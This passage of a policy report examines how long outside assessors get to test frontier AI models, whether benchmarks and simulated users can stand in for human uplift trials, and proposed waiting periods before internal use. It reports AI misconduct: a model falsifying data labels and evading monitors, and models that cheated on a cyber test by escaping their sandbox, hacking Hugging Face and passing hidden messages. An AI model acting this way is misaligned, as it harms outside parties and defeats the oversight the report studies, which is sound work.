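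Finally, the developer may change the model during the trial. If this happens in week five, the team can either finish with the old version and estimate how the new one differs, or start again with new participants. The team can reuse the prepared tasks and approvals in a restart, but not the original participants, because they have already spent five weeks learning the work.

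## Can faster methods stand in for the slow ones?

A fast method can replace a slow one if earlier studies have shown that its results predict the slow method's results. Assessors have too few human uplift trials to show this for any benchmark. Developers can also avoid some slow tests by assuming that a model is dangerous and protecting it accordingly, or by testing only what has changed since the last model.

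### How medicine uses quick measurements

A surrogate measure is a quick measurement that researchers use to predict the result of a slow one. A company may have to follow thousands of patients for years to show directly that a drug prevents strokes, but it can measure their blood pressure after two months.

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) names two conditions for a valid surrogate. Patients who do better on the surrogate must also do better on the real outcome, and treatments that improve the surrogate more must also improve the outcome more. For drugs, blood pressure meets the second condition well. Across 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, larger falls in blood pressure went with larger falls in the risk of strokes and heart failure. But Manyara and colleagues don't assume that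 this holds for a procedure that lowers blood pressure by destroying nerves around the kidneys.

A surrogate can meet the first condition but not the second. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two such drugs with a placebo in 1,498 patients. The researchers stopped it after an average of ten months because patients on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo, as Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) recount in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*.

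Weak surrogates are common. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of cancer trials in which 52% of the surrogates had a low correlation with survival and only 23% a high one. Often nobody reports the correlation. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* found that British appraisals of cancer drugs gave a measure of association for only 6 of 37 surrogates.

### What would validate a benchmark

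*The use of validated and nonvalidated surrogate endpoints* describes three levels of evidence for a surrogate: a plausible mechanism, a consistent association with the outcome, and randomised trials in which the two change together. Biology benchmarks are mostly at the first level, because it is plausible that a model that answers laboratory questions well also helps novices in a laboratory. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, few if any have been validated even as measures of the skill they are named after.

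To reach the third level, assessors would need several uplift trials that use the same task with different models. Each model gives one point, with its benchmark score x and its measured uplift y. The assessors fit a line, y = a + bx, and use it to predict the uplift of a new model. The 95% margin of error on that prediction is at least

t × s

where s is the typical distance of the points from the line and t depends on how many points there are. Suppose y is the ratio of success with AI to success without it, and s is 0.2. With three points, t is 12.7 and the margin is at least ±2.5, which is useless. With five points it is ±0.64, and with ten it is ±0.46.

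At one model every six months, collecting five data points takes two years. Trials that test several models at once would be quicker. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* raises the same problem in medicine, where validating a surrogate can take years and so offset much of the time it saves. Once validated, though, a benchmark could be used for many models.

Developers could then skip the trial for any model whose benchmark score is low enough that even the upper end of the predicted range of uplift is below the dangerous level. The score can later stop predicting uplift accurately, for example if developers train on similar questions and raise the score without making the model more helpful. Assessors would therefore have to repeat the trial occasionally to check the predictions.

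*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a design that could supply such points outside biology. The design pairs an updated version of CORE-Bench with an experiment in which people try to reproduce the results of scientific papers, with or without an AI agent.

### A large effect on a computer

The computer-based novice study by Zhang and colleagues is faster than a laboratory trial and closer to real use than a benchmark. Novices answered questions from eight sets of biology tasks, using the internet alone or the internet plus several AI models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks, usually one each. The time limit was 1.5 hours for most questions and 13 hours for the longest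 task.

The study's factor of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure in the two groups. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than threefold. Results varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Working with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
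| Coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

The comparison with experts favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Ten people answered most of the questions, so the results also depend heavily on who they were. Still, an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The AI models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% alone, and novices using them scored 25.3%. A benchmark that tests only the model can therefore overstate how well novices do with the model's help.

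### Why was the effect in the laboratory so small?

In the Active Site laboratory in 2025, novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than novices without it. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the contrast with the computer-based study, because the two ranges of estimated effects barely overlap. Starting from 5% accuracy, the computer-based study's 95% interval corresponds to a 2.4-fold to 5.3-fold improvement, while the pooled laboratory estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62.

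Another explanation is that laboratory work requires manual skill that a chatbot can't supply. Romero-Severson and colleagues consider lack of skill, more than lack of knowledge, to be the usual barrier. This explains why few people finished, but not by itself why AI made so little relative difference. Suppose a novice needs both the right information and manual skill, and one novice in ten has the skill. If AI raises the chance of getting the right information from 20% to 60%, the success rate still triples, from 2% to 6%. The relative effect shrinks only if the internet group finds the information anyway or the AI gives the wrong information.

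Both probably happened. The internet group had up to 156 hours to search, and Hong and colleagues report that both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. In the computer-based study, AI's advantage disappeared on the long virology task, where every participant received the key scientific paper. That result is weaker evidence than it looks because some models refused to help and the participants' instructions were incomplete.

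*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed the laboratory participants' conversations with AI and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them. Hong and colleagues had noticed that people with AI requested their first materials sooner, but requested the right ones no more often.

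Novices may also not know what to ask. Experts wrote the questions in the computer-based study, whereas people in the laboratory had to work out what had gone wrong. Four in ten of the AI users in the laboratory never uploaded a photo. But those who used the AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

The most direct evidence is for wrong advice, which appears in the transcripts. If that was the main obstacle, the laboratory result will probably soon be out of date, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models give more accurate advice. If the main obstacle was manual skill, a new trial should again find little effect. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on that, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.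 All these writers work with SecureBio, a biosecurity group that also builds benchmarks and helped run the computer-based study, so a repeat by an independent team would be especially useful.

Meanwhile, assessors could put the questions that novices asked in 2025 to each new model and have experts grade its advice. This would take days and would reflect novices' needs better than an exam written by experts. Developers are also making their tests more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which the model carries out a simulated laboratory procedure. More realistic tasks are more plausible surrogates for trials with people, but only those trials can validate them.

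### AI systems as users, graders and testers

A simulated user is an AI model that plays the part of a person in a test. It can finish a conversation in minutes, much faster than a person could, and thousands can run at once. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people. Both groups had to get an AI customer service agent to complete 165 tasks, such as changing a flight.

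The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human users and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The results in the table, where GPT-4o is the simulated user, suggest why.

| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated users also tended to give all the relevant details at the start, whereas people left things out and got annoyed. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When the researchers told one model how real users behave, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

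*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones, so assessors can't correct the error by subtracting a constant. The simulated users were also least realistic as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

Simulated users do better at ranking AI systems. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated users' rankings of AI assistants closely matched people's rankings for mathematics tutoring and document writing. Accurate rankings are useful for choosing between two versions of a model, but a risk assessment usually has to compare a model with a fixed threshold, so it also needs accurate absolute scores.

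AI graders have a similar problem. In the customer service study, GPT-5.1 rated the agent more humanlike than people did, by 55% of the length of the scale, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. Simple automatic scoring did no better. Users considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes, although known errors in the benchmark may explain some of that gap.

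Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users widely and checking a smaller set of tasks with people. The smaller set can also correct the result. The assessors take the average score over all the simulated tasks and add the average difference between people and simulated users on the tasks that both did. If simulation is cheap enough to repeat almost without limit, and the two kinds of score vary equally, the variance of the corrected result is

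2(1 − ρ)σ²/n

Here n is the number of tasks that people did, σ² is the variance of their scores, and ρ is the correlation between people's and simulated users' scores on the same tasks. An estimate from people's scores alone has a variance of σ²/n, so this correction helps only if ρ is above 0.5. At ρ = 0.8, 100 tasks done by people, combined with simulation, are as informative as 250 done by people alone. At ρ = 0.3, the assessors would do better to ignore the simulated users.

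A model could stand in for the novices in a human uplift study only if it made the mistakes that novices make. If its messages contain the right technical terms and follow-up questions, the AI assistant will look more helpful than it would be to a real novice.

AI testers are most useful when their findings are easy to check. Reviewers can confirm a jailbreak by trying it, whether a person or a model found it. OpenAI's automated searches found jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra that four private firms had missed. When an AI tester finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret, particularly if the tester comes from the same developer as the model it tests, because the two may share blind spots.

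### Assuming that the model is dangerous

A developer can skip the wait for an uplift trial by treating the model as if it had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections without having established that the model needed them. These protections include stricter measures against misuse for weapons and stronger security against model theft. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic took this precaution partly because its own trials had found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons.

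The choice between releasing a protected model now and waiting for the trial depends on costs per week. Let D be the value of having the model in use, and c the cost of the safeguards, including harmless requests that they block. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, h the expected harm if it is dangerous and unprotected, and e the share of that harm that the safeguards prevent. Releasing the protected model is better than waiting if

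c + p(1 − e)h < D

Suppose D is 100, c is 10, p is one half and h is 1,000. If the safeguards prevent 95% of the harm, the left side is 35 and the developer can release. If they prevent only 70%, the left side rises to 160 and the developer should wait.

The developer therefore needs to know how well the safeguards work, and no longer needs to know exactly how dangerous the model is. That usually saves time, because expert red-teaming takes weeks and an uplift trial takes months, but assessors still can't skip the red-teaming. In the computer-based novice study, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Only 11% of participants had used Opus 4, so the result is weak evidence about ASL-3, but it shows how poorly ordinary safeguards worked in 2025.

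The method doesn't work for every model or every harm. If anyone can download the model, users can remove its safeguards, so e is close to zero. A filter that blocks weapons questions doesn't reduce users' growing dependence on a chatbot. At the highest thresholds, the developer may have no safeguards strong enough, in which case assuming the danger means not releasing the model. People outside the company bear most of h, which gives the developer a reason to underestimate it.

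Precaution also removes some of the pressure to find out whether a model is actually dangerous. US drug regulation partly addresses a similar problem through accelerated approval. The Food and Drug Administration accepts a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", and the company must then run trials to confirm the benefit (*Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies*). An AI developer could likewise release a model with safeguards, finish the uplift trial afterwards and relax the safeguards if the result is reassuring. The comparison is limited because the victims of a weapon, unlike patients offered a drug, can't decline the risk.

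### Testing only what changed

Many releases are modest updates, and repeating every slow test for each would be wasteful. The developer can instead identify what changed and repeat the tests that the change could affect.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New filter on the same model | Safeguard tests |
| Same model with memory or new tools | Agent tests and elicitation, then safeguard tests |
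| Some further training | Quick capability and behaviour tests, then slow ones if the scores move |
| New training method or much larger model | The full assessment |

Quick tests can stand in for a full assessment if the last full assessment left a comfortable safety margin and the tests can detect relevant changes in the model since then. A nearly saturated benchmark can't detect such changes, and OpenAI's launch tests couldn't detect the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update.

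Small changes can also add up. Suppose the danger threshold is a score of 80, the last fully assessed model scored 60, and a developer skips the full assessment whenever a model scores less than 4 points above its predecessor. If each update gains 3 points, none triggers an assessment, and the seventh reaches 81. The developer can prevent this by comparing every update with the last fully assessed model. The second update would then show a gain of 6 points and trigger an assessment.

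Comparing each model with that fixed reference also keeps measurement errors from building up. If each comparison between neighbouring models has an independent error of 2 points, the sum of nine comparisons has an error of 6 points, while a direct comparison between the first and last models has an error of 2 points.

Because elicitation keeps improving, each full assessment also needs an expiry date, even if the model itself doesn't change.

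## How much time do outside assessors get in practice?

Where figures have been published, outside assessors of recent frontier models have usually had between three days and three weeks. That is enough time for automated tests and some expert red-teaming, but far too little for a human uplift trial. Many review lengths are unpublished, and the published figures don't all measure the same thing.

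### Three ways to count the days

METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release. The review window, from when assessors get a model to the decision to use or release it, was therefore at most 28 days. METR had access for at least 22 of those days, until it shared its preliminary results, and public documents don't make clear whether it kept access after that. METR says the work itself took three weeks, which included 17 weekdays. The review window, access period and working time were all much shorter for o1-preview, which METR tested in September 2024.

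| Count | GPT-5 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Days from access to release | 28 | 9 |
| Days of access | At least 22 | At least 6 |
| Weekdays of testing | 17 | 5 |

"Four weeks" and "17 weekdays" both accurately describe the GPT-5 assessment, but "four weeks" sounds like considerably more time. None of the counts includes the number of people who did the work. Two parties can also disagree about how long the same assessment lasted. For METR's work on o3, miclchen quotes OpenAI as giving 15 days and METR as giving three weeks.

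The release date can also be unclear. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, announced a limited preview for a small group of partners, at the US government's request. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July. An assessor who received the model on 16 June would have had 10 days before the first date and 23 before the second.

### The published figures

The table's figures up to April 2026 come from a list by miclchen that quotes system cards and assessors' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 researched the list, with human spot checks and corrections, and miclchen advises readers to check the originals. Later figures come from developers, assessors and the press, including SC Media for the tests of Fable 5 and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

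| Model and release | Assessor | Time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Access until testing ended |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Most of the work |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | Work |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Work |
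| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | Access to release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Work |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Testing |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Testing of two checkpoints |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | UK AISI | At least 2 days | Safeguard tests |
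| Mythos 5, June 2026 | METR | Not published | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not published | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | Testing |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI | Not published | – |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Access |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | No access | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | UK AISI | 4 days | One cyber security test |

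METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, while UK AISI reportedly had none. ITPro, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to give the institute the model before release but did give it to similar US organisations. It was the first Anthropic model the institute had not tested in advance. Anthropic had not explained the decision when ITPro published its article. UK officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among US companies, although a government spokesperson said the institute still works closely with Anthropic.

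### What assessors left undone

Apollo had access to GPT-6 Astra for three days and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. According to OpenAI, that was enough time for 30,000 runs of one test, in which the model labelled data for a simulated research project. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. By the rule of three, the falsification rate with that explanation is below 0.015% at 95% confidence.

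Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour in Astra, but at its highest reasoning setting the model mentioned being evaluated in about half of the samples. Given this awareness and the limited time, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Apollo had faced the same problem with Opus 4.6, and gave no formal assessment of that model.

UK AISI ran four tests related to how well people can monitor Astra's reasoning, but didn't complete the ones in which the model acts as an agent. It found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but didn't establish whether the model could do so in practice. The institute noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. OpenAI ran its own agent tests and found that Astra sometimes evaded monitors when told to, but there was no independent check of this finding.

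METR assessed Anthropic models twice in 2026. For Mythos 5, it used a minimal set of tasks, including 38 of its hardest software tasks, and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic quotes METR's conclusion that a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

For Mythos 5.1, METR received much more information: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. Anthropic reports that METR relied mainly on this evidence and supplemented it with three tests of its own. METR still called the assessment preliminary. Such information can save assessors days of testing, but they then have to trust the developer's account.

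Some gaps would remain even if assessors had more time. METR argues that traditional pre-release testing can't rule out that a model has learned to evade its developer's monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A simpler gap is that UK AISI never verified GPT-5.5's final safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argues that the public therefore doesn't know whether they are good enough.

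### Has the time shrunk?

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says that the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter and that the change affected both staff and outside groups. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023.

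The newspaper's report is well sourced, but its comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate how much testing time was cut. Six months looks like the length of a whole testing campaign, whereas "less than a week" is how long particular testers had. miclchen found no published figure for how long any one outside expert had access to GPT-4. Outside red-teaming of GPT-4o started about two and a half months before release, again with no figures for individual testers. METR had at least two weeks with o3, which OpenAI released in the same month as the newspaper's report.

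METR has had more time for its assessments since early 2025. Its three assessments before April 2025 lasted just under seven days on average. The four since then with a published length averaged 16 days, counting o3 as 15 days and ten business days as 14. The table also includes two METR assessments of unknown length, but even if each had lasted only one day, the average since April 2025 would be 11 days. Those two are among the table's three METR assessments from 2026, so these figures are too incomplete to tell whether METR's time has fallen again this year.

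UK AISI's figures look more like a decline, at least for Anthropic's models, from eight days in November 2025 to three working days in February 2026 and no access in September. However, three releases from one company are weak evidence of a trend. The June figure adds little because it records how long the institute had been testing when it reached a particular result, and the full testing period may have been longer.

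Assessors can also do less testing in the same number of days than they used to, because agents now work on harder tasks for longer. GPT-6 Astra's median time on UK AISI's hardest cyber range was 42.6 hours, so a three-day window is too short for two runs of that length in a row.

### What the public record leaves out

There is too little evidence to make claims about the industry as a whole. OpenAI describes results from five outside organisations that tested GPT-6 Astra: Apollo, UK AISI, SecureBio, Irregular and Gray Swan. It gives a number of days only for Apollo, which had three. The average across all five would be three days if the others had the same amount of time, but more than 17 days if they had three weeks each.

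It is also unclear whether the missing figures would raise or lower the average. Assessors have a reason to mention that they had little time when this explains a weak result, and developers have a reason to mention that they gave assessors a lot of time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

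OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review, which it understood as a check for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR asks readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

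### The developers' side

Developers can reply that outside access is only a small part of the testing. Soon after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra might reach the Critical level, so its staff had probably been assessing the model for weeks before the release on 3 September. One part of its automated red-teaming used about 200,000 GPU-hours, or more than eight days on 1,000 of the reference chips. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself, and its most important evidence on whether the model could automate AI research came from its staff's everyday use. Neither company has published how long it tested these models internally in total.

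Evidence from internal use also takes time to collect. Anthropic considered its alignment evidence somewhat weaker for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5 because staff had used the newer model less.

Outsiders can also find things that a longer internal assessment doesn't. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra could have attacked a computer system outside its assigned hacking task but never did. UK AISI built a different test, based on recent incidents, in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The test was entirely simulated, and Astra may have detected this, but OpenAI learned about the behaviour from a team with limited time.

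The developers' other argument is that many releases change little. Anthropic released four models or pairs of models in the 12 weeks from 9 June to 1 September 2026. It judged that Sonnet 5 did not advance its capability frontier and that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5. An outside team that spent ten business days on each release, one after another, would have spent eight of the 12 weeks on a single company's models. Assessing only the two releases that Anthropic considered an advance would have taken four weeks.

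That saving depends on the developer correctly judging which releases matter. By September, Anthropic was describing Opus 5 as its previous frontier. Opus 5 scored 160.73 on Anthropic's combined capability index, and Mythos 5 scored 159.46. The difference is well within the margin of error, so Anthropic may not have been wrong in July. But when two models are this close, a developer can't reliably tell at release which one needs the longer assessment.

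## What review windows do rules and proposals set, and what do they hold back?

Developers mostly decide for themselves how long outsiders can test a frontier model, because few official review windows bind them. Those windows apply mainly to public release, and by then a developer's own staff may have used the model for months. In November 2026, several writers, including Anthropic's chief executive, proposed waiting periods for that internal use. How much any of these windows holds back depends on how long it is, when it starts and what happens when it ends.

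### Windows before public release

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has the clearest official minimum. Its Appendix 3.4 gives evaluators at least 20 business days for most evaluations. That is four weeks, twice as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1. Because the 20 days are a minimum for the evaluators' work, a slow evaluation doesn't lead to automatic approval.

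The EU rules are less clear about models that a developer uses only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that the EU and US rules of 2025 focus on systems offered to outside users. One of the three gaps they identify is ambiguous scope, which could let an internal system escape the oversight lawmakers intended.

A minimum number of days doesn't guarantee much testing, because evaluators can lose most of that time to a low cap on requests. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent testing organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that covers such working conditions, including evaluators' access and independence.

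In the United States, the executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary pre-release review of up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. A framework for the scheme followed in August. A three-day review would also meet the order's terms, and a developer that declines to take part can release its model without review. The government can still act after a release, as it did when its export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

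Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI safety by the end of November, when *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the states had led AI regulation so far. One proposed law is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from Representative Obernolte dated 22 July. It defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, except when access is given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so use by the developer's own staff is not deployment. But large developers would have to publish a safety framework explaining how they decide whether to deploy each model and whether to use it internally.

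The bill's rules for these frameworks set no fixed time for reviewing a model. Their deadlines are for paperwork, such as publishing the framework, which a large developer would have to do within a year of enactment or within 90 days of first qualifying as large, whichever is later. The developer would choose its own review times, and an outside auditor would check once a year whether it had followed its framework.

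### What if the government misses its deadline?

OpenAI proposed a mandatory federal review in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, analyses the proposal clause by clause. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would evaluate the most capable models and their safeguards before public release. A law would set a deadline for the review, but OpenAI did not suggest a number of days or define when the review period would begin. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

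OpenAI wants the deadline to protect iterative deployment, the practice of releasing models in frequent steps and learning from each one. Khan accepts that there is a legitimate case against letting a single government body decide what companies may release, but objects that the requirement is weakest when CAISI is busiest. Suppose CAISI has three teams, each team needs the whole period to review one model, and five developers each submit a model in the same week. Two models then reach the public without a review. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could deliberately submit in a busy week.

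Khan suggests funding CAISI well enough to keep up, or changing what happens when it is late, for example by giving it a limited extension. With an extension, the last two models in the example would wait for a free team. More money would shorten the queue only slowly, since Khan expects the shortage of experts to limit CAISI more than computing does. CAISI also has no agreed way to measure some of the risks on OpenAI's list, such as loss of control, so no team can assess those risks by a deadline until someone designs a test.

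Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed giving the government more power. Its framework follows the example of US aviation regulation and would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails its tests.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

If all of these windows applied only to public release, a company could still use a new model to build its successor. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for AI systems building better versions of themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes a speed limit on this process among five principles for legislation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it to improve future ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes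 his description of the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". That is a reason to have a wait, but not a reason to choose 60 days over 30 or 120.

Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), who quotes the commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait far too short. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports Amodei's view that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

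As worded, the commitment blocks only capability research, so staff can use the new model during those 14 days for customer support, security work or safety research. The wait ends whether or not the model has passed any test. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and this was hard to judge for Opus 5. Someone also has to tell capability research apart from other work. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* raises this problem for the rule it prefers, a ceiling on risk. Auditors could enforce that ceiling only if they could recognise when a company is using AI to automate AI research.

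On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the first main stage of training, from November to January. It used the time to shift staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues. The 14-day wait ends on a fixed date, but Anthropic will extend this delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January.

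annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a legal minimum that would hold back much more. The developer would file a fingerprint of each checkpoint with an auditor, and staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing until X days later. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90, because more capable models have problems that short tests are less likely to reveal, such as those that involve memory, long tasks or many agents working together.

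The rule would apply once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

Training could continue during annawang's waiting period. If the wait blocked training too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Research methods would also keep improving in the meantime, so progress might jump once training resumed.

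If the developer files a new checkpoint every g days and each must wait X days, then after the first wait, the newest model that staff may use is always between X and X + g days old. With weekly filings and a ten-day wait, it is 10 to 17 days old. With weekly filings and a 90-day wait, it is 90 to 97 days old, and about 13 checkpoints are waiting at any time. Assessors could hardly give all 13 a full review, so they would have to choose which to test thoroughly.

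When a review period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose a developer saves a nearly finished checkpoint on day 0, ends training on day 20 and gives assessors the model on day 30. A 14-day review period would end on day 14, 34 or 44, depending on which of these events starts it. If it starts with the checkpoint, it would end before the final model exists.

Other proposals restrict which models can be used for research instead of setting a short review period. An AI Futures Project proposal, cited by annawang, would allow only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier to do or assist AI research. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposes letting companies use only publicly released models for internal research. Outsiders could check compliance with Brinton's rule more easily, since everyone can see which models are public, but it would also give developers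 another reason to hurry a release.

| Rule or proposal | Length | Clock starts | Holds back | When time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Evaluators' work | Mainly public release | No automatic approval |
| US executive order | Up to 30 days, voluntary | Before release | Public release | Developer may release |
| OpenAI's June proposal | Not specified | Not specified | Public release | Developer may release |
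| Amodei's recommendation | 60 to 90 days | End of training | Work on more capable models | That work may begin |
| Anthropic's commitment | 14 days | End of training | Work on more capable models | That work may begin |
| annawang's scheme | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | Filing of the fingerprint | All internal use except safety testing | Internal use may begin |
| Brinton's rule | Until public release | – | Internal research | – |

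### Should a review come before internal use?

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 showed that a model can do harm before any release window opens. The breach happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models had reduced safeguards so the test could measure the full cyber risk, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

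*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on the test. Their environment was isolated except for an internal service that supplied approved software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to break into other OpenAI systems and reach the internet. Guessing that Hugging Face stored files useful for the test, they hacked into the company and took information that raised their scores.

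日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report based on OpenAI's documents, reports that agents that should have been separate from one another left messages in the software service. The service failed on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

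The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a review window before public release would not have applied to it. Booth adds that no law governs the security of internal deployments. California and New York require companies to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, with no minimum damage.

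In a post that Axios quoted after the breach, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He expected a smart misaligned model to cause harm during training or internal tests. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already recommended emphasizing earlier testing and better capability forecasts over additional tests just before release. The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* opposes delaying public release unless developers also delay development and internal use. If developers delay only the release, they keep the benefits of the model while the public knows less about what it can do.

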